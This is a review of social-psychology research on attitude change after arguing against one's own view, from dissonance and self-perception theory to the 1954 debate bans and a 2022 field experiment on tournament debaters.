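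In the first experiment, 40 students, randomly assigned to four groups of ten, wrote a forceful essay in favour of a ban on certain speakers. The groups differed in pay (50 cents or $2.50) and in whether students were free to decline. Thirteen other students gave their opinion without writing an essay. The second experiment used two experimenters, as Rosenberg had. Its 50 students included a comparison group, and the essays argued that a university should act in place of its students' parents. Half of the writers committed themselves before hearing the terms, as in Rosenberg's study, and the rest stayed free to refuse. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (Kuru, 2011), a summary of the two experiments, gives the averages below. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for opinions closer to the essay's position.

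| Experiment and condition | 50 cents | $2.50 | No essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker ban, free to refuse | 2.96 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Speaker ban, no choice | 1.66 | 2.34 | 1.71 |
| University as parent, free to refuse | 3.64 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| University as parent, committed in advance | 2.68 | 3.46 | 2.56 |

In the first experiment, on the speaker ban, students who were free to refuse ended 1.25 points above those who wrote nothing if they were paid 50 cents, and level with them if they were paid $2.50, which matches Cohen's result. Among students who had no choice, 50 cents had no effect and $2.50 raised the average by 0.63, which matches Rosenberg's. In the second experiment, the smaller payment raised the average by 1.08 and the larger by 0.16 when students were free to refuse. When they were not, the increases were 0.12 and 0.90.

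Both camps could therefore say they had been right about their own experiments, and it soon became the standard reading that choice decides which effect appears. The same crossed pattern appeared twice, on two topics, which is good evidence by the standards of the time, though ten students per group is very few.

The reconciliation is incomplete. Dissonance theory explains why $2.50 did not change the attitudes of students who chose freely, since the money justified the essay. It does not explain why the same payment failed to act as a reward for them, when it evidently did for students who had no choice. Reinforcement theory does not explain why freedom would cancel the effect of a large payment. To cover all four groups, one has to assume that dissonance operates only when students have a choice and reinforcement only when they do not, and neither theory predicts that.

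The effect of choice also reversed with payment. Among students paid 50 cents, those free to refuse ended 1.30 points more favorable to the speaker ban than those who were not. Among students paid $2.50, those free to refuse ended 0.70 points less favorable. Averaged over both payments, free choice increased support for the ban by only 0.30 points in the first experiment and about 0.1 in the second. Later researchers mostly dropped the payment and compared free writers with instructed ones. In effect, they kept only the low-payment condition, where Linder and his colleagues had found a large advantage for choice. Vaidis and colleagues failed to find that advantage in 2024.

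### Other conditions that reversed the effect

The type of task, as well as choice, might explain why payment had different effects in different studies. Carlsmith, Barry Collins and Robert Helmreich had reported in 1966 on male high-school students who received an extra 50 cents, $1.50 or $5 for calling a dull task enjoyable. The smallest payment changed opinions most among boys who said this to the next participant in person, while the largest changed them most among boys who wrote it in an anonymous essay. The three psychologists suggested that writing such an essay might cause no dissonance, because a college student who lists arguments for a view he rejects can regard this as a sign of an open mind. Rosenberg preferred the explanation that dissonance applies to simple acts such as a short lie, while an essay makes the writer elaborate and rehearse arguments, as the Yale researchers had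 said.

Helmreich and Collins (1968), in *Studies in Forced Compliance*, reported that five earlier attempts to get the dissonance effect with public essays, most of them unpublished, had failed. Payment had either made no difference or, as Rosenberg had found, produced more attitude change when it was larger. They then tried recordings. Sixty-six men at the University of Texas, all strongly opposed to government control of family size, were paid 50 cents or $2.50 to argue for it. Some gave their name, home town and subject on video and promised not to reveal their real view until the end of term. Others made the same video but recorded an explanation to follow it. A third group made an anonymous audio tape.

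The smaller payment produced more change in both video groups. The larger payment produced slightly more in the audio group, but that difference could be due to chance. The men who were paid 50 cents and could not take their words back changed most, moving from the bottom of a 31-point scale to four points past its middle. Keith Davis and Edward Jones had found in 1960 that people who expected to be able to take a statement back did not change their attitude. In this experiment, the chance to explain oneself did not reliably remove the effect of payment. Three of the six men who refused to take part came from the group that changed most, so part of that group's greater change may reflect who stayed in it. The same problem had spoiled Kelman's comparison.

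Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, used the dull task again with 108 women and varied payment, choice and how much harm the lie did. As at Duke, small payments changed attitudes more than large ones when the women had a choice, and less when they had none. Both effects appeared only when the lie had unpleasant consequences for the listener, so an essay that is simply filed away might produce neither.

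### How to make compliance feel free

To study choice, an experimenter must make participants believe they can refuse while getting almost all of them to agree, because those who remain after many refusals would be unusually willing. Festinger and Carlsmith did not vary choice, but their script already did this. The experimenter presented a sudden difficulty that the student could fix, said they would like to hire him "if you would be willing to do this for us", and asked, "Do you think you could do that for us?" If the student hesitated, the experimenter added that it would take only a few minutes. Three of the 51 students asked declined. Helmreich and Collins ended their request with "Can you help us out?" and lost six of 72 participants.

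Linder, Cooper and Jones varied how much choice they gave students about writing the essay. In the free condition of the first experiment, the experimenter told the student that the decision to write was his own. In the other condition, he acted as though the student had already agreed by volunteering for the study. The essay and the money were the same in both conditions. In the second experiment, the free students heard the whole offer and were then invited to write if they still wanted to. This timing was essential because Rosenberg's students had also agreed to something, but too early for their agreement to cover the essay or the fee.

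Such wording does not always make students feel they have a choice. A student who mainly remembers the pressure to help has a justification for his essay, so the experimenter has unintentionally put him in the no-choice condition.

The high-choice instructions in Vaidis and colleagues' procedure derive from these scripts but omit the payment. Lehr and colleagues adapted the technique for GPT-4o by telling the model in one condition that it could choose which essay about Putin to write.

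## Rival explanations of the attitude change, 1965 to 1996

Festinger's explanation depends on discomfort, which nobody had measured by the mid-1960s. He and Carlsmith inferred it from ratings of a dull task, and Linder, Cooper and Jones from ratings of a speaker ban. In 1965 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that such ratings could arise without discomfort.

### Bem's self-perception theory

Self-perception means inferring one's own attitude from one's own behaviour, as an observer would. Suppose a classmate reads the student's essay in favour of higher tuition fees and knows that she could have declined to write it. He will probably conclude that she has some sympathy for the increase. If he learns that she had no choice, or that she was paid well, he can infer much less from the essay. Bem thought that the student interprets her own essay in much the same way when she rates her attitude.

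He wrote in 1972 that people learn their attitudes this way only "partially", and to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous (quoted in Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024, *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*). A person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer" only in that case. A student with a firm and familiar opinion on fees has strong internal cues, so she should learn little about her opinion from her essay.

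Bem tested the idea on speakers themselves in 1965. He trained students to answer questions truthfully under a light of one colour and to lie under a light of another. He then had them say that particular cartoons were funny or unfunny under one light or the other. Their later ratings of the cartoons agreed better with what they had said under the "truth" light. The students seem to have used the light as a clue to whether they had meant what they said.

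In his better-known study, from 1967, he played 75 undergraduates a recorded description of a student who had done the spool and peg tasks at Stanford. Some heard nothing more. Others also heard that the student had accepted either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, and then listened to him telling her so. All of them estimated how enjoyable he had really found the tasks, on Festinger and Carlsmith's scale from −5 to +5.

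| | No lie | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own ratings, 1959 | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Observers' estimates, 1967 | −1.56 | +0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers rated the tasks duller than the participants had, but their ratings of enjoyment were also by far the highest for the student who was paid one dollar. The gap between their ratings for one dollar and twenty was 2.48 points, compared with 1.40 in the original experiment. Bem had already found a similar match between observers and participants for Cohen's experiment with essays on the New Haven police.

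These observers had lied to nobody and had no discomfort to reduce. They could reason that a man paid one dollar to praise a task is more likely to at least partly mean it than a man paid twenty. Since a person can work out the pattern in the ratings from a description, the pattern is not by itself evidence of discomfort. The same caution applies to language models, because a model's context window may contain its essay and the instructions for writing it, which together amount to such a description.

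But the simulations don't establish that the Stanford students reasoned like the observers. Observers can predict a reaction without sharing the feeling that causes it, as when a man pulls his hand off a hot stove because it hurts.

### What the observers did not know

In 1968 Russell Jones and four colleagues, among them Linder and Brehm, pointed out that Bem's observers didn't know the participants' earlier opinions, while the participants knew their own. An observer who hears that a student defended the police for 50 cents may suppose that the student never much objected to them. He is then guessing what kind of person agrees to write such an essay, not how writing it changes someone. When Jones and his colleagues told observers more about the participants' initial opinions, the observers' estimates stopped matching the dissonance results.

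Bem and H. K. McConnell replied in 1970 that participants may not know their original attitude either by the time they rate their current one. They asked students who had just argued against their own view to recall the opinion they had given a week earlier. The students tended to report their new opinion, apparently unaware that it had changed. This weakens the objection considerably, though people who have successfully reduced their dissonance might also forget what they used to think.

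Results are more mixed when observers watch an experiment in person. Calder and colleagues paired each participant in their dull-task experiment with an observer, who saw her do the task and then praise it. The observers' estimates of enjoyment largely followed the participants' ratings, including the reversal in the effect of payment. But observers thought that women who had a choice about praising the task enjoyed it least, whereas self-perception theory predicts that free praise should look the most sincere. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that estimates also depend on what observers pay attention to. Observers relied on the participant's apparent inner motives when they concentrated on her, and on the external pressures on her when they concentrated on her situation. An experimenter can therefore make a simulation succeed or fail by describing the same events differently.

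After ten years of debate, some psychologists doubted that attitude ratings could ever decide between dissonance theory and self-perception theory, because each was loose enough to explain most results that the other predicted. However, only dissonance theory proposes that the participant feels discomfort.

### Looking for the discomfort

If dissonance works like hunger or another strong drive, it should help people learn simple material and hinder them with complex material. In 1967, Alan Waterman and Edward Katkin found that dissonance helped people learn simple material, but they found no hindrance with complex material. Michael Pallak and Thane Pittman found only the hindrance in 1972.

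Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, used a less direct method and got a much clearer answer. They reasoned that people who feel tense after writing an essay will change their attitude only if they blame the tension on the essay rather than on something else.

The participants were 77 male first-year students who believed they were testing a drug. Each swallowed a pill that had no effect. The experimenters told some students that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects. While waiting for the drug to work, the students each wrote an essay in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, for what looked like an unrelated study. Half were given a choice about writing it, and the others were given little choice. They then rated the ban on a 31-point scale, where higher numbers meant stronger agreement.

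| | Pill "causes tension" | No side effects | Pill "relaxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | 3.4 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| Little choice | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those who were free to refuse to write the essay scored 4.6 points higher than those who had no choice, which is the usual effect of choice. The difference disappeared when students could attribute their tension to the pill. It almost doubled when they expected the pill to relax them, presumably because students who felt tense despite a relaxing drug concluded that the essay must bother them a great deal.

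Self-perception theory has trouble explaining this. A student's essay and his freedom to refuse are the same in all three cases, so an observer has no reason to think he dislikes the speaker ban more because his pill is supposed to cause tension. The groups were small, though, with about a dozen students in each. The pill study also infers tension from what happens when people have something to blame for it, rather than measuring it.

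Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves (1978) changed arousal directly by giving students real drugs while telling them that the pills were inert. Students who took a mild sedative hardly changed their attitudes after writing an essay against their own view, while those who took a stimulant changed them more than usual. Croyle and Cooper (1983) looked for arousal by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Students who freely wrote against their own view had a larger and more lasting rise in conductance than others. However, attitude change was measured in a separate experiment, so Croyle and Cooper did not find both effects in the same people.

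Arousal can also occur without discomfort, as when a person sweats from excitement or from the effort of composing an awkward argument. People associate pills with illness, so a pill may have led the students in the 1974 study to read any arousal as unpleasant. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, therefore used prism goggles instead of a pill and told participants to expect either pleasant or unpleasant sensations from them. Participants who could blame the goggles for an unpleasant feeling did not change their attitudes, while those who expected a pleasant one did, even though the goggles explained their arousal equally well. People seem to be trying to get rid of the unpleasantness rather than the arousal.

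In two experiments published in 1994, Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine finally asked participants about their discomfort. Students wrote essays for a policy they opposed and rated how uncomfortable, uneasy and bothered they felt, some before giving their attitude and others afterwards. Students who had chosen to write reported more discomfort than the comparison groups if they rated it before their attitude. If they rated it afterwards, when they had already shifted towards the essay's position, their discomfort was back to an ordinary level. The second experiment replicated this result and ruled out an explanation based on self-perception.

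This is the closest match to what Festinger described, since the discomfort appears and then subsides once the attitude has changed. But the comparison is between different students, and brief self-reports of feelings are as open to demand characteristics as ratings of tuition fees. Harmon-Jones, Willardt and Harmon-Jones also point out in *Discrete emotions of dissonance* that most research on the theory did not measure participants' emotional experience.

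### Positions near to and far from one's own

People might infer their attitudes from their behavior on some occasions and change them to reduce discomfort on others, so evidence of discomfort does not refute Bem. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that which theory applies depends on whether a person finds the position she argues for acceptable. Besides the position she likes best, the positions she finds acceptable make up her latitude of acceptance, and those she finds objectionable make up her latitude of rejection. For example, a student who would prefer a freeze in fees might accept a rise of 2% and object to anything above 5%. Self-perception theory should explain any change in her attitude if she argues for 2%, and dissonance theory should explain it if she argues for 10%.

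To test this, they again gave some participants something else to blame for any tension they felt. This removed the attitude change among people who endorsed a position in their latitude of rejection, whose final attitudes were about the same as those of people given little choice. The change remained among people who endorsed a position in their latitude of acceptance. Having something else to blame for tension only matters if there is tension, so this second group had apparently moved towards the position without discomfort.

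The proposal was a sensible compromise, and it fits Bem's own restriction of his theory to weak internal cues. People often have no settled opinion on whether a position slightly beyond their own is acceptable, so they can infer one from their behaviour. But the proposal leaves Bem's theory little of what he had wanted it to explain, because the essays on the New Haven police, the speaker ban and higher tuition fees all defended positions that their writers clearly rejected.

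### Is the discomfort about oneself?

Festinger applied dissonance to any two thoughts that do not fit together. One of his examples was a man who stands in the rain and notices that he is not getting wet. His former student Elliot Aronson thought that the theory worked best when one of the thoughts was about oneself. In Aronson's revision, as summarised in a Michigan State University thesis by Opsincs, dissonance arises when a person acts differently from how his self-concept leads him to expect. On this account, the Stanford student was uncomfortable because he thought of himself as decent and had just deceived someone, while a practised liar who knew he was one should have felt no discomfort.

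This self-consistency account predicts that people who expect to do badly will prefer to do badly. Aronson and Carlsmith tested this in 1962 by giving students false scores on a test of judging people from photographs. Students who had scored poorly several times and then suddenly scored well changed many of their correct answers when they had a chance to repeat the last part, which suggests that they preferred a score that fit their idea of themselves. Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results.

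In a 1969 experiment by Elizabeth Nel, Helmreich and Aronson, students who opposed legalising marijuana recorded a speech in favour of it for a small or large payment. Among students paid the small amount, attitudes changed most when they believed their audience had no opinion yet. Aronson could explain this as a conflict with the students' view of themselves as decent people, who would not mislead an easily led audience. Others concluded that the students were troubled by the harm to their audience, regardless of how they saw themselves.

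Claude Steele accepted that the self was involved in the attitude change but denied that people were trying to be consistent. On his account, people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and writing an essay against their own view threatens that self-image. They can restore it by changing their attitude, but anything else that reminds them of their worth should work equally well.

Steele and Liu (1983), in *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation*, tested this with 76 college students. According to Shultz and Lepper (2000), in *Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, the experimenters selected students who strongly opposed higher tuition fees and persuaded them to write in favour of a substantial increase. Some then filled in a questionnaire about economic and political values before reporting their attitude. Only half of these students cared a great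 deal about such values.

Students who had a choice and went straight to the attitude question moved further towards supporting the increase than students with little choice. Filling in the questionnaire first removed this change among students who held the values, but not among the others. Distraction or delay cannot explain the difference, because both groups spent the same time on the same questions. The questionnaire also did nothing to reconcile the essay with the student's opinion, so Steele and Liu concluded that the motive does not include a need for consistency. Two further experiments supported this conclusion, one with a different topic and value, but each had only 24 participants.

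Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Festinger's theory already gives more weight to important thoughts, and affirming a cherished value may make a tuition essay seem unimportant. Linda Simon, Jeff Greenberg and Brehm found in 1995 that reminding people of weightier issues was enough to reduce their attitude change. However, *The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations* reports that people who affirmed a value and then received feedback contradicting it became uncomfortable again. This fits Steele's view of affirmation as a repair that can be undone.

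The two accounts of the self disagree most plainly about people who think well of themselves. Aronson expects these people to change their attitudes more, because the essay conflicts more with their view of themselves, while Steele expects them to change less, because they can reassure themselves by thinking of their other merits. Experiments have found both results, perhaps partly because writing an essay can lead people to think about either the standard they have broken or their other merits.

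### Consequences, and essays in the wastebasket

By the early 1980s, researchers had added several conditions to dissonance theory. The person had to choose freely, be unable to take the statement back, and bring about a foreseeable, unwanted result. Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that a single process explained these conditions. In their account, a person acts, sees that the result is unwanted, and asks who is responsible. If she chose the act and could have foreseen the result, she holds herself responsible and feels arousal. Once she attributes the arousal to what she did, she changes her attitude so that the result no longer looks bad. A student whose essay may raise fees can stop worrying if she decides that higher fees are a good idea.

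Part of the evidence dated from 1970, when Cooper and Stephen Worchel repeated the dull-task experiment and found that a small reward changed opinions more than a large one only if the listener believed the lie. In 1979 George Goethals, Cooper and Anahita Naficy had students argue for a policy they opposed, then told them that their arguments would go to officials who might act on them. The students' attitudes changed if they had known this beforehand or could reasonably have guessed it, but not if it came as a complete surprise. The committee in the tuition experiments fits this account because it gives the essay a consequence that the student knows about before she agrees to write it.

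Patrick Gosling, Maxime Denizeau and Dominique Oberlé reported in 2006 that students who first rated how responsible they were for an essay used the scale to deny responsibility, and then did not change their attitudes. Asking about responsibility or perceived choice before measuring attitudes may therefore prevent the change the experimenter is trying to study.

Scher and Cooper's *Motivational Basis of Dissonance* tested the account by removing the inconsistency. They had some students write essays that agreed with their own view, and led some of them to expect that the essay would have an unwanted effect on its readers. They found signs of dissonance whenever writers felt responsible for a bad outcome, whichever side they had argued. If so, arguing against one's own view matters mainly because it so often leads to results one doesn't want.

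Aronson disagreed, and he too studied people who said what they believed. In 1991 he, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone asked students to record speeches urging teenagers to use condoms, and then to recall times when they had not used one themselves. These students became more determined to use condoms in future. Aronson argued that they changed because they discovered their own hypocrisy, since a speech that might save lives had no unwanted consequences. Cooper and Stone later replied that unprotected sex can itself have terrible consequences.

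In *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary* (1996), Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues tried to remove consequences completely. Participants tasted a pleasant or an unpleasant drink, then were given high or low choice about writing a sentence saying they liked it. They threw the paper away afterwards, so nobody would read it. Among those who tasted the unpleasant drink, participants with high choice rated it more favourably than those with low choice. The researchers found similar changes in two further experiments, which used a boring text instead of the drink.

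A defender of Cooper and Fazio can reply that writing a falsehood is itself an unwanted result. But "consequence" then covers the inconsistent act itself, and the theory is hard to tell apart from Festinger's. The more modest reading is that consequences strengthen dissonance but aren't necessary for it. Earlier experiments that found no effect without consequences had small groups and could easily have missed a weak one. However, the sentence about the drink was a one-line lie about the writer's own experience, like the praise at Stanford, and writing an essay about public policy that is then discarded might still not change the writer's attitude.

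### What each account predicts

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) programmed three of these theories into simulated participants. They note that the theories often make indistinguishable predictions in the standard experiments. The table shows why choice is a poor way to distinguish the theories, and where discomfort, improvisation and distance distinguish them better. "Dissonance" here means Festinger's theory with the condition of choice that Brehm and Cohen added.

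| Account | Free choice | Discomfort | Improvising arguments | Distance from one's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scanning | Not required | Plays no part; resentment of the task interferes | Drives the change | No definite prediction |
| Dissonance | Required | Drives the change | Not required | Larger distance, more change |
| Self-perception | Required, or the act says little about the person | Plays no part | Not required | Works best near one's own view |
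| Self-consistency | Required, or the act does not reflect on the self | Comes from falling short of one's self-image | Not required | Matters if the act feels dishonest or foolish |
| Self-affirmation | Required, or the act is no threat to the self | Comes from the threat; affirming another value relieves it | Not required | Matters if it adds to the threat |
| Aversive consequences | Required for responsibility | Comes from responsibility for a foreseeable bad result | Not required | Matters only through how unwanted the result is |

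## Students who debate both sides, from the 1954 dispute to field experiments

In switch-side debate, each student argues both for and against the same motion. American college debaters in the 1950s debated one national motion all year, and at many tournaments a team argued for it in half of the preliminary rounds and against it in the other half. Some tournaments instead admitted teams of four, with two members for each side. Elsewhere, students who disliked one side had to argue it anyway or not compete. Dissonance theorists thought self-persuasion required perceived choice, which these students lacked, at least over which side to argue.

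Janis and King started their research with the impression that debaters come to accept positions they dislike. In 1954, the year their first experiment was published, some American colleges cited this possibility as a reason to keep their students out of debates.

### The motion on Communist China

The motion for 1954–55 proposed that the United States give diplomatic recognition to the communist government of China. Official policy was firmly against this, and the Senate had not yet censured Joseph McCarthy, the senator who led the hunt for communist sympathisers. The Military Academy at West Point, the Naval Academy at Annapolis and the Merchant Marine Academy banned their students from debating the motion, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954). The Naval Academy proposed a different subject to Dartmouth's debaters, who refused it.

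*‘See It Now’ May Picture Winstead* (1954), in Wake Forest College's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, reported the official reasons. The army did not want cadets debating a controversial subject when national policy was already settled, and West Point suggested farm subsidies instead. The navy thought that arguing for recognition amounted to upholding the communist party line, and that it would expose midshipmen to misrepresentation and give the communists a propaganda device. Roanoke College in Virginia reportedly would argue only against the motion, because a congressman had warned a Duke University debater that quotations from the debater's speeches "may embarrass you for the rest of your life".

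Four state teachers' colleges in Nebraska also banned the motion. Time magazine quoted the president of the college at Kearney, who did not want students to "spend half their time arguing the Communist side". *Debating Danger* (1954), an editorial in The Harvard Crimson, complained that other colleges dismissed the arguments for recognition as Soviet propaganda.

Most of these reasons concern how other people might treat the speaker or use the speech. In *Debating Conviction*, a later history of the dispute, Greene and Hicks mention a different worry, that speaking for recognition would make debaters more open to communist appeals. This is a prediction of self-persuasion, whereas the other objections would stand even if no debater changed his mind.

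Opponents of the bans appealed to free speech. Princeton's debaters sent telegrams comparing the bans to Kremlin methods, and Karl Wallace, president of the Speech Association of America, refused to change the motion. Time reported that President Eisenhower said cadets and midshipmen were students as well as servicemen and should be allowed to debate the motion. The academies kept their bans. *Council Enters West Point Debate*, an article in Harvard's student paper, reported that West Point hosted the national tournament in April 1955 while its own team only watched.

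Whether students have a right to argue for recognition is a separate question from whether a tournament may require them to. A student could defend that right and still object to arguing a side he thought wrong.

### Sincerity, exercise and inquiry

Richard Murphy made that objection in 1957 in "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides". As Greene and Hicks summarise his argument, debate is a form of public speaking, where a "public statement is a public commitment", so a speaker should say only what he believes. Students may prefer one side out of conviction, but they had to set their convictions aside to take part in tournaments.

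Some defenders rejected Murphy's starting point and regarded a debate as a teaching laboratory, where students could safely try out arguments and beliefs. The opponents and the judge in a tournament round know that the schedule assigned the sides, so a speech cannot mislead them about the speaker's opinion. This answer works less well for people outside the room. The congressman who wrote to the Duke student evidently expected the public to hold a debate speech against the student as if he had meant it.

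Murphy assumed that a student has a conviction before he speaks, but others thought the student should examine both sides before forming one. Their reply depends on whether arguing for a position makes people favour it, which psychologists can test. If it does, the student's conclusion will depend on which side he happened to argue, or argued last, as well as on the merits. Equal practice on both sides might cancel the bias, but nothing in the reply guarantees this.

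Self-persuasion would also complicate Murphy's position. A debater who comes to believe his assigned case is no longer insincere, but he believes it because the tournament assigned it to him.

Dennis Day went further than the other defenders in 1966. He thought that "true believers" were a greater danger to democracy than people without firm opinions, and that the best protection was to make students argue against their convictions. Murphy had condemned this as an imposition, but Day considered it the main benefit. He thought students would learn to express what other people believe, and would transfer their commitment from particular policies to open debate as a way of making decisions.

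### What kind of citizen the practice forms

Greene and Hicks returned to the dispute in their 2005 article "Lost Convictions". They accepted much of Day's description of what debating both sides does, but denied that the result is neutral. In their account, a debater has first-order convictions about particular policies, such as abortion law, and a second-order conviction that free debate is the right way to decide between policies. They said that training students to debate both sides weakens their attachment to the first-order convictions and strengthens the second-order one.

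Greene and Hicks connected this change with the Cold War, when Americans pointed to free speech as proof of their country's superiority over the Soviet Union. They argued that debate training therefore passed on a national ideology under the name of universal virtues. They also connected the change with class, because professional experts claim authority by appearing detached from their own opinions, and not everyone gets the education that teaches this detachment. They objected that the practice favours one model of democracy while being presented as open to all of them, but they did not conclude that debaters should speak only from conviction.

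Students soon began quoting the article in tournament rounds to attack the format they were competing in, according to *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debating website The 3NR.

In 2007 Eric English and colleagues argued that debating both sides guards against fundamentalism because it teaches students to break down "us versus them" thinking. They saw the resistance to the 1954 bans as evidence. Greene and Hicks replied that this argument confuses conviction with fundamentalism. They have a point, since someone can hold a firm view on abortion and still listen carefully to people who disagree.

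Other defenders claim less. Steiner and Panetta (2021), drawing on a 1993 article by Star Muir, argue that the research needed to debate both sides teaches students to evaluate evidence in public controversies. Mitchell (2010), in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, describes American government agencies that use structured debates in intelligence assessment and policy planning. The University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate* responds to the complaint that a motion about slavery would force someone to argue that slavery was good. It argues that an issue can have more than two sides, so students have other ways to switch.

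Lawrence Grandpre, one of several critics who write about race in debating, objects to the separation of words from deeds. He argues that teams use Black suffering as a reason for or against a proposal and value it by whether it wins the round. White students, he says, can even use Black radical writing to defeat Black opponents. Like Murphy's objection, his does not depend on whether debating changes anyone's opinions.

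Participants in the dispute also make, or assume, three predictions about debaters. The first is that they drift towards whichever side they last argued. The second, a blunt version of Greene and Hicks's account, is that they stop holding convictions. The third, made by defenders, is that they become more moderate or better informed. Evidence for one prediction need not support the others. A student might drift a little after every round and still vote the same way all his life, or learn a great deal about China without becoming more moderate. Researchers have tested the first prediction most directly.

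### A field experiment at four tournaments

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at two in-person tournaments, in Munich and Rotterdam, and two online ones, run from Amsterdam and London. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and completed 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. They were about 21 years old on average and had debated for more than two years.

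In each round, two teams of two argued for the motion and two argued against it. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare, without research. Debaters completed a survey at the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions. They completed another between preparing and speaking, and another after the hour-long debate, before they learned the result.

One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. A figure that high would help the side arguing for the motion. To measure confidence, they asked how likely it was that teams for the motion would come first in at least half of the parallel debates.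 They excluded the debater's own debate so that the answer would reflect the strength of the case rather than the debater's opinion of his own skill. Debaters also chose one of nine ways to divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement.

The table compares debaters assigned to argue for a motion with those assigned to argue against it. Positive numbers mean debaters leaned towards their assigned side.

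| Measure | Gap before the debate | Same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 |
| Donation to a cause on that side (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The two groups held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. Fifteen minutes of preparation made their beliefs diverge, before anyone had made a speech. Greenwald had seen something similar in 1969 among students who only expected to write an essay. In the online tournaments, the adjudicators, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between those of the two groups.

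The gaps remained after an hour of hearing the other side. The changes during the debate were small enough to be due to chance, although the study could have missed a modest change. The increase in confidence is also smaller than it looks, because the second confidence question appeared only online, where the gap was already 6.9 before the debate.

The effect is weakest on donations, the measure closest to an attitude. A donation to a campaign at least reflects an evaluation of a policy, whereas beliefs about survey results and about who will win are not evaluations. The donation gap before the debate could easily be due to chance. The gap afterwards probably was not, but it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion*, based only on the face-to-face tournaments, had reported that debaters were more willing to donate to causes on their assigned side.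 The online tournaments did not reproduce this before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the online debaters, who were short of time and less closely supervised, rushed the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated. Even if they are right, the evidence for a change in attitude is much weaker than the evidence for a change in factual belief.

### Paying debaters to be accurate

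The researchers also paid for accurate answers to the questions about facts and confidence. A debater who gave a statement a probability of *r* per cent won a prize with probability

$$w = 1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2,$$

where *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true. If he reports 60, his chance of the prize is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.76. If he reports 80, it drops to 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.72.

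In the online tournaments, the prize was 5 euros for some questions and 50 for others. The larger prize did not clearly reduce the drift toward the assigned side. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was smaller with the large prize (5.0, compared with 9.0), but that difference could be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears, because a debater who wanted to look loyal to his side could shade his answer while losing little money. Under the formula, a false report lowers the chance of winning by the square of its distance from the real belief. Shading an answer by seven points lowers it by 0.07², or about half a percentage point. With a prize of 50 euros, the expected loss is about 25 cents, and less in practice because only two answers per person counted for payment.

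Other features of the experiment make it less likely that debaters were only showing loyalty to their side. They know that a random draw is no evidence of their side's merits, and they are too used to the draw to find it suspicious. Only 19% guessed what the researchers were studying, and excluding them did not shrink the effect. Debaters were also willing to concede points. After the debate, the online participants counted more arguments for the other side than they had before.

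### Who drifts, and for how long

The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among debaters with below-median experience and 4.1 points among those with more. The two groups hardly differed in confidence. Practice may teach people to discount their own case when they judge facts, but the people most easily swayed may also quit debating sooner.

Before the debate, participants had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this one-sided preparation accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, 44% of the effect on confidence and 58% of the effect on donations. This partly supports biased scanning, which does not require people to choose their side freely. However, the estimates come from a statistical model, because the researchers did not control how many arguments people thought of. Most of the drift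 in factual beliefs remains unexplained.

Adjudicators predicted the effect fairly well. Online, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was within about half a point. Debaters evidently have a bias that experienced people around them know about.

Averaged over the three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies that the researchers collected. Selective publication may have inflated the laboratory figure. The tasks also differed, as people in the laboratory bargained over wages, gave financial advice or tried to convince others of their own ability. The effect also varied by motion. On one about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, so an experiment with a single motion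 could give a very misleading result.

A final survey at the online tournaments repeated the factual questions from the start. On the second day, the effect was still 80% as large as straight after the debates, although participants had since argued about at least one unrelated motion. The researchers could not contact them after the tournament, so they could not measure whether the effect lasted for weeks or years.

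It also does not test the practice that Murphy attacked, because each round had a new motion and nobody argued both sides of the same one. The students of 1954 might have moved towards recognising China after arguing for it and away after arguing against it, ending the year where they began. Or they might have kept whatever view they held after their last round. An experiment that varied the order of sides could distinguish these outcomes.

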